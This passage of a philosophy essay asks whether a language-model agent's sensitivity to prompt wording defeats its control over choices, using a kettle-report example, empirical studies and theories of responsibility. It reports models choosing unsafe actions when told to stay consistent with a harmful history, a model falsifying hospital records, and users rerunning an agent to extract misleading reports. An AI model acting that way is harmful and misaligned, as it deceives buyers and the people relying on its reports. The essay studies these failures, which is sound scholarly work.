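| Manipulation | A forged memo says the regulator has waived the warning | No, if the agent can tell that it is forged |

The argument from prompt sensitivity needs a change that makes neither option better nor worse. A change of form meets that condition. New evidence can make an option better or worse, so an agent that ignored the broken thermometer would be worse at acting on reasons. Framing is harder to classify, because people choose their words for a purpose and a reader may reasonably infer something from the choice. Only a large effect of form, or of framing that carries no information, counts against an agent's claim to control.

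### Subtracting the sampling baseline

If the engineer runs the kettle task once with each wording and gets two different reports, the new wording may not be the cause, because two runs of the original prompt already differ 18% of the time. This rate is the sampling baseline. Anyone who attributes a difference to the new wording has to show that reports differ between the two wordings more often than this baseline.

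Subtracting the baseline from the rate of flips between single runs can make a moderate shift look tiny. Suppose the disclosure rate is 0.9 with one wording and 0.75 with the other. A run of each will differ 30% of the time (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75). Two runs of the same wording will differ 18% of the time for the first and 37.5% for the second, which gives an average baseline of 27.75%. The excess is only 2.25 points, although the disclosure rate fell by 15. For a choice between two options with rates p and q, the excess over the average baseline is (p − q)². It is better to run each wording many times and compare the rates. Even then, the engineer's 100 runs of each wording are compatible with a true difference of anything from about 5 to 25 points.

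A related measure, normalized entropy, describes how widely a model's answers to one prompt are spread:

NE = −(1/log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ

K is the number of possible answers and pₖ is the share of runs that give answer k. Normalized entropy is 0 if every run gives the same answer and 1 if the runs divide equally among all K answers. With five possible verdicts and 15 runs, a 14–1 split gives 0.15 and a 12–3 split gives 0.31. It measures how spread out the answers are, not which answer is most common, so an agent that discloses in 90% of runs has the same value as one that omits in 90%.

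### Everyday dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 129,156 verdicts on rewritten versions of 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not judge any posts, rewrote each one in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged who was at fault, at temperature 0.4. A verdict counted as flipped if it differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs of the original post.

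In another test, they did not change the post, only how they asked for the verdict. The last three rows of the table below come from 100 unedited posts.

| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Surface edits, such as an added remark about the weather | 7.5% |
| Persuasive additions, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| Retelling from a different viewpoint | 24.3% |
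| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions into the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Giving no instructions at all | 55.0% |

(The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that comes before a user's message.)

The sampling baseline averaged 8.3%, ranging from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits change verdicts little more often than sampling does, whereas a change of viewpoint clearly changes them more often. The second conclusion is safe, but the first rests on an uneven comparison. A post counts towards the baseline if any of three runs disagreed, which gives it more chances to count than a flip, which compares only one new run with the usual verdict. If each post gets at most two different verdicts, a like-for-like baseline would be between a third and two-thirds as large, or roughly 3% to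 5.5% on average. Surface edits would then have a real effect of perhaps two to five points, which is still small.

Most of the flips came from posts on which the models' verdicts already varied between repeat runs. Normalized entropy, calculated from 14 such runs, predicted which verdicts would flip, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped 54% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other person. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the post was rewritten to end with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of a question, three of the four switched to blaming him. The switch may be reasonable, since a person's refusal to consider that they were wrong is some evidence about how they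 behaved.

Changes to the instructions are more troubling, because they add no information about the conflict. In a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts, verdicts under different structured sets of instructions agreed only 67.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest of the four models from run to run, yet moving its instructions into the system prompt flipped 39% of its verdicts, compared with 11% for Claude. The 55% figure is less reliable, because another model sorted free-form advice into the five categories, and human annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of such cases.

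Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, flipped 19.4% of their verdicts in the instruction tests. All of these models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

### Trolleys and labels

The trolley problem asks whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that a reasoning model favoured saving the larger number more often than GPT-4o did. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated their experiment with four OpenAI models and varied the prompt. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers in 100 runs.

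| Prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("Should I pull the lever?") | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| "No or Yes" in place of "Yes or No" | 14 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
| Full description of the case | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| "Is it morally permissible?" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

The prompt change mainly affected whether GPT-4o would answer, though its jump from 14% to 99% is the kind of result that makes people doubt whether a model has moral views at all. With the original prompt, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of runs, which Himmelreich attributes to safety training that a request for advice sets off. "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are also different questions, since someone can think an act permissible without being willing to recommend it. The only change in the table that affected form alone, the order of "yes" and "no", made no difference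 to GPT-4o.

Stable answers can also mislead. GPT-4o-mini said "yes" to the trolley question even when the prompt reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its consistency is little evidence of what it would favour. In the footbridge version, where saving five people means pushing someone to their death, its "yes" rate was 92% when the question was whether pushing was permissible and at most 7% otherwise.

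Himmelreich also found by accident that a sampling baseline can go out of date. GPT-4o said "yes" to the original prompt in 30% of runs on March 5, 2026 and in 14% on March 14, with the same model version and settings. The rates were stable within each session, so something in OpenAI's service had probably changed. An engineer who tested two wordings a week apart could easily mistake such a change for an effect of the wording.

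Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked models which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They also made an irrelevant change to the prompt, relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". This changed 53% of Llama 2 7B's answers, 38% of Mistral 7B's, 36% of Llama 3 8B's and 20% of those of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Sampling at temperature 0.6 must account for some of this, since a model that picked at random would change half its answers without any relabelling. But sampling can't easily explain why swapping which group came first changed 78% of Mistral's answers, so Mistral was probably following the position or the label. A version of OLMo, another open model, chose "Case 2" 99% of the time, so it does not appear to have weighed the two groups much.

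### From verdicts to actions

An agent that files reports has to act as well as give verdicts. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play repeated games in which cheating had a higher payoff than cooperating. In one, the model ran a technology company and could gain customers by training its product on data that violated users' privacy. The rate of moral action ranged from 7.9% for Qwen3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini.

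GPT-4o cooperated 20% of the time when the game was only about payoffs and 68% of the time when cheating meant breaking a contract, violating privacy or polluting. All nine models cooperated more when the game had moral stakes. Paraphrasing the prompt changed the moral score by an average of only 1.8 percentage points. One would hope for this pattern from an agent that responds to reasons, but the paraphrase test covered only GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in two versions of the games.

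Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, found a more mixed result with a simpler choice. Eight models divided a sum of money between themselves and a stranger who had no say, under eight system prompts and ten neutral wordings of the task. Most models usually split the money evenly. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" had little effect, but the long one that DeepSeek uses for its own chatbot made several models more generous on the same task. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin", although the abbreviation is no reason to be more generous. Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout, so this sensitivity varies a good deal between models.

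Adding one sentence to a prompt can make some newer models switch from safe choices to mostly unsafe ones. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 scenarios in which the agent had supposedly already taken three harmful actions, such as buying a leaked exam paper and studying from it. The model then chose its next step from two safe and two unsafe options. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe step. Adding a sentence that told the model to stay consistent with its earlier strategy raised their unsafe rates to between 91% and 98%. With the same sentence added, smaller models from the same companies chose unsafe steps less often, at 14% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano.

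A swing from 0% to 98% is far too large to be sampling noise. The sentence that caused it was an order from the operator, and the invented history made that order harmful. When the earlier actions were all safe, the same sentence left every model's unsafe rate at 8% or below. The kettle agent would be in a similar position if the manufacturer told it to follow the approach of earlier reports, all of which had concealed defects. The models' willingness to obey is alarming, but it is a different failing from sensitivity to trivial changes of wording.

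Rodríguez Salgado tested form separately by reordering the four options, a change irrelevant to the choice. Under the neutral prompt, this cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's unsafe rate from 76% to 47%, while Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 stayed at or near zero. The three were leading models in early 2026, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones. All the models ran at temperature zero, with reasoning switched off where possible, so the results may not apply to agents that think before acting.

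### Naming a safety lead

A change of role can alter behaviour for good reason. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

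Teams of Mythos Preview agents scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent running the same model. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. Teams often failed to test the finished program, and agents that found a problem tended to treat it as somebody else's.

Srinivasan and colleagues then told the manager to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change any file. Across the models, this raised the safety score by 26 points, enough to close the average gap of 24. Most of the gain came from the team testing the program, noticing harm and trying to fix it. Telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility did not reliably help, which suggests that the word "safety" in the prompt did not cause the gain. A safety lead has a duty and powers that the other programmers lack, so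 it has a reason to act differently.

Naming a lead worked reliably only when combined with a written safety specification. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest team gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's behaviour in one role or on one task is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in others.

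### How far verdicts predict actions

Most research on prompt sensitivity in moral questions studies what models say about a case, but whether the kettle agent is fit to be blamed depends on what it files. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared what models say with what they do by writing two versions of each scenario, one asking which option a character should choose and the other making the model that character. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can report the true average emergency wait of 38 minutes or alter the records to show 29 and earn a bonus that would protect three jobs. OLMo-3-7B consistently judged that the administrator should report the true figure, but when it was the administrator, it entered the false one in 20 of 32 runs.

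In 19% of the scenarios in which OLMo was open to temptation, it usually took an option it had judged wrong. That share fell to 10% when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure and rose to 58% when the system prompt ordered the wrong action. So about half of the 19% was not due to temptation. The model had reasoned before judging but had to act immediately. Letting it think about the stakes before acting brought its choices closer to its judgments.

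Later training seems to matter more than the underlying model. Meta's version of Llama 3.1 8B showed the gap between judgment and action, while Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 trained from the same original weights, showed no detectable gap. These are all small models. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, reports that the gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents (2026)* adds that agents have far more possible actions than a questionnaire offers, so its answers are weak evidence of what an agent will do.

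In 74 of the 208 main scenarios, OLMo's judgment was unstable across repeated runs, so there was no settled verdict from which to predict its actions. But unstable judgments can't fully explain the gap between its judgments and its actions, because the gap was, if anything, wider when its verdicts were firmest.

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the connection between judgment and action inside three open models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2. These models sometimes judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred it to the alternatives. Chen and colleagues altered the models' internal activity to push the judgment strongly towards "block". This changed the preference for the action only 1% to 4% as much as an intervention aimed at the action itself.

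In that experiment, however, the judgment could become stronger or weaker without changing the written verdict. In a further test on Mistral, the preference for the action hardly changed when the written verdict stayed the same, but it shifted strongly when the verdict switched between "allow" and "block". The written verdict affected the model's next step more than the internal state behind it did. Editing the kettle agent's working notes is therefore a more promising test than asking the agent, in a separate conversation, whether companies should disclose defects.

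## Whether prompt sensitivity defeats control

Premise P3 of the argument from prompt sensitivity is that an agent cannot choose on the basis of its value judgments if a change that makes neither option better or worse alters what it does. Whether this is true depends on how well an agent must respond to reasons to have control. Pettit describes control as a disposition to respond reliably to the considerations that bear on a choice, but he doesn't say how reliably. The best-known answer, from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, is that an agent needs a capacity to recognise reasons and act on them, but this capacity can be far from perfect.

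### How much responsiveness is enough

In *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) begin with the "mechanism" behind an action, the process that actually led to it, such as ordinary deliberation. They keep the mechanism the same and imagine that the agent has a sufficient reason to do something else. The agent is strongly reasons-responsive if it would recognise such a reason and act on it. It is weakly reasons-responsive if it would do otherwise for such a reason in at least one possible situation. They reject the first standard as too strong and the second as too weak.

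The strong standard would excuse everyone who acts against their own better judgment. For example, an employee might know that a report is misleading but file it anyway to get a bonus. The employee has a sufficient reason not to file the report and doesn't act on that reason, and people ordinarily blame the employee for this.

The weak standard, by contrast, is too lenient. Suppose an agent omits every defect from its reports unless the test records mention a death on a Tuesday. It passes because there is a possible situation in which it has a sufficient reason to warn buyers and does so. Whiteley (1992), in *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility*, criticised an early version of the theory on these grounds and proposed limiting the kinds of reason that count.

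Fischer and Ravizza's later solution, moderate reasons-responsiveness, sets different standards for recognising reasons and for acting on them. The agent must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to an outsider who knows its values and beliefs. But it needs to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in only one possible situation. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, explain the first requirement with a man who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket but doesn't see $1,001 or $2,000 that way, which shows that he hasn't grasped why the price matters. A kettle agent would show the same failure if it treated a 6% failure rate as a reason to warn buyers but not a rate of 7% or 20%.

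The low standard for acting is the more disputed half. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses an objection by Mele, who describes an agoraphobic man who can't bring himself to attend his daughter's wedding next door but would run out of the house if it caught fire. The fact that he would flee a fire hardly shows that he could have gone to the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza defend the low standard by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. This is doubtful for people, and there is even less reason to assume it of language models, whose behaviour on one task is a poor guide to their behaviour on another. The philosopher Michael McKenna would require the agent to react in more than one possible situation.

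Sampling makes the low standard almost worthless for a language-model agent. At temperature 1 nearly every text has some probability, so there is always a possible run in which the agent discloses the fault, but an agent that discloses by luck has not reacted to a reason. An engineer therefore has to compare how often the agent warns buyers when there is good reason to with how often it does so when there isn't.

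### Nearly doing the right thing

Coates and Swenson keep Fischer and Ravizza's standard as the minimum for responsibility and add that responsibility above it comes in degrees. In their example, Marcia and Thomas each promise to collect a friend from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia is depressed and can hardly get off the couch, while Thomas wants to watch a film he has already seen many times. Both would have gone for a million dollars, so both meet the minimum. But Thomas would have gone if there had been something slightly duller on television, while Marcia would have needed a drastic change in her situation. Coates and Swenson conclude that Thomas is more to blame, because the nearest situation in which he acts on a sufficient reason is more like the actual one than Marcia's is.

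Surprisingly, the kettle agent's sensitivity to wording can make it more to blame for an omission on their measure. Suppose it omits the overheating when asked to "put together the safety write-up" but would have disclosed it if asked to "write the safety report". The same good reason to warn buyers is present in both cases, and the requests differ only in a few neutral words, so the agent resembles Thomas. An agent that would omit the fault under any wording, unless the records described a house fire, would resemble Marcia.

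Considering how close an agent was to a better action helps show that prompt sensitivity does not always excuse it. But if an agent changed its mind with every rewording, a slightly different prompt could make it disclose a fault it had omitted or omit one it had disclosed. We would not call that agent highly responsible, so we also have to consider the wider pattern of what changes its decisions.

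### Shifts that follow reasons

Two hypothetical agents each disclose the overheating in 90% of runs with the original prompt. The engineer tries three changes, with these invented results.

| Prompt | Agent A discloses | Agent B discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| Neutral rewording | 89% | 45% |
| Records show the base was only slightly warm | 40% | 88% |
| Records show a kettle caught fire | 99% | 77% |

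Both agents moved by an average of 20 points, so a score that measured only the amount of change would rate them equally sensitive. But Agent A discloses more often as the danger grows, and rewording the prompt hardly affects it. Agent B is less likely to warn buyers about a fire than about a slightly warm base, and a few neutral words affect it more than either change in the evidence. A person who knew Agent A's values could make sense of its choices, but no one could make sense of Agent B's.

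Control therefore depends more on how far an agent's choices follow reasons than on how much they vary. When new evidence or a new duty calls for a different choice, a change shows that the agent is responding to reasons. Being assigned the role of a marketing writer might reasonably change the tone of the agent's report, but it would not make the kettle safer.

We need to check the agent's notes to see whether framing affected its recognition of a reason or its response to that reason. "6% of kettles failed" and "94% of kettles passed" describe the same results. If the agent works out the same risk from each but omits the fault more often after the second, it has recognised the reason and failed to act on it. If the second wording leads it to judge the fault trivial, it has failed to recognise the reason, which concerns Pettit's condition of value judgment more than his condition of control.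 The changes in moral verdicts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found are mostly evidence about recognition. A forged memo from the regulator can mislead even an agent with perfect control, and if the agent had no way to detect the forgery, its excuse is ignorance rather than a lack of control.

P3 was written for changes of form. In the running example, the neutral rewording lowered disclosure from 90% to 75% although the notes recorded the same judgment. Suppose the agent discloses in 5% of runs under either wording when the engineer edits the notes to call the fault trivial. Its judgment then changes the disclosure rate by 85 percentage points with the first wording and 70 with the second. If each choice is a single draw and the engineer uses the same random numbers for both wordings, then with the original notes the agent discloses under both wordings in 75 runs out of 100, omits the fault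 under both in 10, and chooses differently depending on the wording in the other 15.

So P3 is false as a general claim. The rewording weakens the link between the agent's judgment and its act but leaves most of it in place. P3 would be true of a rewording that made the disclosure rate the same whatever the notes contained, because the agent's judgment would then have no effect on its act.

### Being addressed as responsible

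Pettit's own later work gives a further reason to reject P3. In a 2015 essay on what they call the hard problem of responsibility, Pettit and the philosopher Victoria McGeer ask what people mean when they tell a wrongdoer "you could have done otherwise". The wrongdoer may have a general capacity to respond to reasons, but on this occasion it did not lead to the right act. McGeer and Pettit answer that the remark is partly an exhortation, like a coach telling a player that she can make the shot. People respond better to reasons when they know that others expect it of them and may call them to account. The capacity that makes someone fit to be held responsible therefore depends partly on their sensitivity to the practice of holding people responsible.

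In *Scaffolding Agency*, McGeer (2018) calls her account of attitudes such as resentment "proleptic", meaning forward-looking. Parents who trust a teenager with the house for a weekend may be treating her as slightly more reliable than she is, and their trust can help her become that reliable.

On this view, some sensitivity to how other people speak is part of human control. An agent that is told "You will answer for this report" may take more care, even though the remark doesn't make the kettle more dangerous. On a strict reading of P3, that improvement would prove that the agent lacked control. McGeer and Pettit would count it as normal for a responsible agent, provided that the remark makes the agent more responsive to the reasons it already had. An agent that became more cautious about everything, and started warning buyers about harmless kettles too, would not meet this condition.

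Evidence is mixed on whether such remarks work on language-model agents. In the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, naming a safety lead helped, but telling every programmer that it was personally responsible did not reliably help. McGeer and Pettit's view fits the first result better than the second, though the lead's new powers may explain much of the improvement.

An engineer could test the idea more directly. After the agent files a report that omits the overheating, a reviewer tells the agent that it knew about the fault and should have warned buyers. The engineer then asks it to write reports on other products in the same conversation. For comparison, a second reviewer only asks for a longer report. If criticism leads the agent to disclose other serious faults more often, without adding false alarms, it has the kind of sensitivity that McGeer and Pettit describe. The improvement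 would normally end with the conversation unless someone saved it in the agent's records or used it in training, whereas a person ashamed of a bad report can remember it for years.

### Seminarians and telephone booths

If small changes in circumstances defeated control, people might not have much of it either. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and record a short talk. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a robbery victim after two religious officials have passed him by, and the others about jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late, some that people were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

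| Condition | Offered some help |
|---|---|
| Time to spare | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Expected now | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Late | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Talk on the Good Samaritan | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Talk on jobs | 6 of 21 (29%) |

(Darley and Batson report the percentages. The counts follow from these and the average scores.)

Hurry had a statistically significant effect and the topic of the talk did not. With 40 students, the study can't show that thinking about the Good Samaritan makes no difference, though writers often retell it as proof of that. The 24-point gap between the topics is compatible with a true effect anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 50 points. The estimate for hurry is imprecise too, since it depends heavily on the 18 students in the two extreme groups.

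In the second famous experiment, a smaller influence had a larger effect. In 1972 the psychologists Alice Isen and Paula Levin put a dime in the coin return of some public telephones. As each caller left, a stranger nearby dropped a folder of papers. According to *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975), 14 of the 16 people who had found a dime (88%) helped pick up the papers, compared with 1 of the 25 who had not (4%).

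The result has not held up well. Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy repeated the telephone experiment in 1974 and found no such effect. Levin and Isen reported in 1975 that finding a dime also made people more likely to post an apparently lost letter. However, FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one attempt to repeat this, a failed one by Weyant and Clark in 1976. The atlas has no entry for Darley and Batson or for the original telephone study. That is little evidence for or against either study, because FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s* lists only 64 studies from the whole decade.

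A dime is no reason to help a stranger, so a large effect from finding one would clearly show behaviour that doesn't respond to reasons. Being late, however, is a reason to keep walking, though not a good enough one if a man may be seriously ill. Darley and Batson point out that the experimenter was depending on the students to arrive. Some students seemed upset after passing the man, which suggests they were torn between helping him and helping the experimenter. Others said they hadn't seen the scene as calling for an ethical decision until they thought about it later. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, the first group recognised a reason to help but didn't act on it, while the second didn't recognise it in time. The dime effect would therefore be better evidence of human irrationality, but it failed to replicate.

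### What philosophers made of the experiments

Taylor (2010), in *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, uses such findings to argue against Fischer and Ravizza. In Taylor's example, Samantha hurries past a slumped man on her way to give a talk. She would have stopped if nobody had told her she was late, and she would be shocked to learn that this made the difference. Taylor calls the remark a subverting cause, meaning roughly that Samantha would not identify with her action if she knew all its causes. Taylor argues that Samantha can meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions and still not be directly responsible for walking past, and that the same is true of many everyday actions for which people blame one another.

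Accepting this would treat people and machines alike by crediting people with less control. It would also excuse too much, because people who deserve blame are often shocked by their own motives. A manager who discovers that he promoted a friend out of vanity may be horrified and wish to disown the decision, but it was still his. Taylor's criterion would be especially hard to apply to a language-model agent. If the engineer told the agent that the phrase "write-up" had caused it to omit the fault, it would probably disown the omission, but its answer would depend on how the engineer worded the question.

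Most philosophers who have replied to the experiments try to preserve responsibility while admitting that people respond to reasons less well than they think. Dana Nelkin argued in 2005 that the real challenge is that the experiments make us wonder how regularly we act with the capacities responsibility requires, which has little to do with whether people have stable character traits. David Brink separates competence from performance. Nine of the ten late seminarians did not help, but this doesn't show that they couldn't, and Brink would excuse them only if the situation had denied them a fair opportunity to do the right thing.

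Manuel Vargas goes further in giving up the idea of a single, all-purpose capacity. He holds that a person may be able to respond to moral reasons in one setting and much less able in another, and that institutions share the task of creating settings in which people respond well. McKenna and Brandon Warmke defend what they call pessimistic realism. They accept that the findings may reveal real limits on people's responsiveness, but they reject the conclusion that nobody is responsible and look for ways people could better resist such influences.

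Brink's distinction is attractive for a single failure, but it can't explain away a stable pattern of failures. Missing one putt doesn't mean a golfer lacks the ability to putt, but if he misses nine in ten whenever someone coughs, his ability to putt around coughing is poor. Vargas's view handles such patterns better, and it is easier to apply to language-model agents because an engineer can measure how an agent performs in each setting.

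### Where people and agents differ

The human experiments support a limited argument from parity. If sensitivity to irrelevant features of a situation were enough to rule out control, people would lack control too. The experiments don't show that people and agents are equally sensitive. Darley and Batson compared different students, each of whom met the slumped man once, so no one knows which of them would have acted differently if he had been less hurried. The engineer can give the same agent the same choice hundreds of times, so evidence that wording changes an agent's behaviour is often stronger than the corresponding evidence about any particular person.

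Retrying is also much easier with an agent. Suppose a salesman wants a report that leaves out the overheating, so he runs the agent 20 times and throws away every honest draft. Even if each run has only a 10% chance of omitting the fault, he has about an 88% chance of getting at least one misleading report. If he tries new wordings and keeps those that seem to work, he will need fewer attempts. The agent starts each run with no memory of the earlier ones, whereas the product manager would remember his previous requests and might well report him.

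Copying widens the difference between AI agents and people. A phrase that makes one copy of an agent disclose less will probably do the same to every copy with the same weights, settings and instructions, and anyone who finds it can pass it on. By contrast, a trick that persuades one tired employee may fail on the next. People also share weaknesses, some of which advertisers exploit, but few are as exact or as easy to look for.

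These differences show that agents are easier to exploit than people, which is a good reason to monitor them. But not all of the differences affect whether an agent controls a particular choice. If someone secretly made 20 copies of the product manager and put the same request to each, she would not lose control of her report. The salesman would just be more likely to find a copy who agreed. An operator could make repeated requests to an agent less likely to succeed by giving it a record of earlier attempts, so it can notice that the same person keeps asking.

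### When a user chooses the words

The salesman's method fits program explanation well. Once he decides to keep going until he gets what he wants, some run is nearly certain to produce a misleading report. He controls whether there will be one, just as the company controlled the outcome when its constitution provided a deputy for every manager who refused. The agent can affect only its own run. If its judgment had an 85-point effect there, it had a good deal of control over that report. But the omission itself may have been a slip that the salesman was waiting for, and most of the blame is his.

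A user who types "write-up" without knowing that the phrase matters causes extra omissions but doesn't control them. Perhaps nobody does, although the manufacturer could be at fault for not testing ordinary wordings. By contrast, a user who writes that the sales team would be grateful for a positive report gives the agent a reason to write one, and giving in to that reason is no more excusable for the agent than it would be for the product manager.

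The user takes over control when the chosen words disconnect the agent's act from its judgment. Imagine that a meaningless string of characters brings disclosure down to 2% whether the notes call the fault serious or trivial. A user who knows this and adds the string is in the position of the scientists who put the device in Clara's head. The agent's conduct now depends on what the user wants and no longer on what the agent judged. An engineer can distinguish this from persuasion by changing the reasons while leaving the words in place. If the string works equally well when the records describe a house fire, it has bypassed the agent's response to reasons. (A prompt may also replace the persona altogether, which raises a separate question about who is acting.)

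### Design as covert manipulation

An AI agent might be manipulated long before anyone uses it. In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (*AI and Ethics*, 2023), Courtenage accepts that companies can be responsible but argues in four steps that machines cannot, because of how they come to have their aims.

- D1. People are not responsible for a choice if someone else covertly gave them the beliefs and desires that led to it.
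- D2. The design of an artificial entity gives it the beliefs and desires on which it acts.
- D3. So artificial entities are not responsible, unless something frees them from their design.
- D4. A collective's human members free it from its design, but a machine has nothing comparable.

D1 comes from Kane's idea of covert nonconstraining control, in which victims do what they want but someone else has arranged for them to want it. Courtenage contrasts it with limiting a person's options. If X secretly ensures that Y can only do things that harm Z, Y may still be responsible for choosing to harm Z, since Y might want to, but if X makes Y unable to conceive of anything except harming Z, Y is not responsible.

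D4 is meant to explain why companies are different. A company's directors can rewrite its articles because of values they hold as people, which did not come from the company's founders, so the manipulation is only partial. Users and developers can also revise a machine, but Courtenage replies that they are not parts of it, so their free will never becomes the machine's.

He also considers three ways a machine might escape. Randomness doesn't help, because the designers built in both the random draw and the instruction to follow it. Letting the machine rewrite its own code doesn't help either, because it would judge each revision by standards that came from the original design. He takes the third more seriously. A robot whose only instruction was to make people happy, and which had to learn how, might have a design so weak that it left room for responsibility. He leaves open how weak the design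 would have to be.

The obvious reply is that other people shape human beings too. Parents choose schools, reward honesty and pass on religious beliefs long before a child can assess them. Courtenage cites the philosopher Michael Garnett for the view that people can be free enough to be responsible despite such influences. But once he allows that influence can fall below a threshold in people, and perhaps in future machines, the fact that a machine was designed no longer settles whether it is free enough to be responsible. That depends on how much influence its makers had and of what kind.

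Still, good parents want their children to be able to question what they were taught, while a manufacturer usually wants a machine that serves the manufacturer's goals. But some parents want only obedience, and at least some of their children can be blamed for what they do as adults. Founding a company is closer to building a machine, because founders set up a company to serve their own ends. Courtenage answers that the company has members with minds of their own. This revives Szigeti's worry that if a company is free only because its directors are, the directors may be the ones in control. Courtenage requires that a company's choices not reduce entirely to those of its members, and he relies on List and Pettit's account of group agency to meet that requirement.

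D2 also fits one of his main examples, a face-recognition system that sorts faces into categories its makers chose, better than it fits a language model. The developers of a language model select training data and reward certain outputs, but they don't specify each of its dispositions, and they often fail to get the ones they want. No developer intended "write-up" to produce more omissions than "report". Prompt sensitivity is thus evidence against the idea that the designers' plan fixes everything a model does. This doesn't show that the agent has control, since a badly made clock also departs from its maker's intentions without controlling what it does. But a critic can't easily argue both that the makers have settled the agent's conduct in advance and that anyone can change it with a phrase.

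Courtenage's criticism of tests that look only at behaviour is stronger. Two agents could respond to reasons in the same way even if a manipulator had built one of them to do so. Fischer and Ravizza accept that history matters, and require the mechanism that produces an action to be the agent's own as well as responsive to reasons. An agent makes the mechanism its own partly by coming to see itself as a fair target of other people's praise and blame. Pettit's control condition has no such requirement and concerns whether an agent can choose on the basis of its value judgments, not where those judgments came from. Someone persuaded by Courtenage's argument should therefore add a condition about the origin of an agent's values, or read one into Pettit's demand that the agent be autonomous, rather than conclude that the agent can't act on its judgments.

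The engineer could run a test that bears on both concerns by adding an instruction from the manufacturer to keep quiet about the overheating and seeing whether the agent still warns buyers. An agent that warned them for good reasons would be using its judgment against the wishes of the people it worked for. Rodríguez Salgado's results are discouraging. Several leading models could respond to the moral reasons, but an operator's order to stay consistent with a harmful history overrode their response.

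### Control over one choice at a time

Prompt sensitivity would defeat control outright only if wording outweighed reasons in nearly all of an agent's choices, and the evidence is much more varied than that. Most of Mistral 7B's answers about whom a car should spare changed with the order of the groups, so it is hard to credit the model with control over them. But reordering the options made almost no difference to two of the leading models that Rodríguez Salgado tested. In Backmann and colleagues' games, moral stakes raised cooperation, while paraphrasing had little effect where they tested it.

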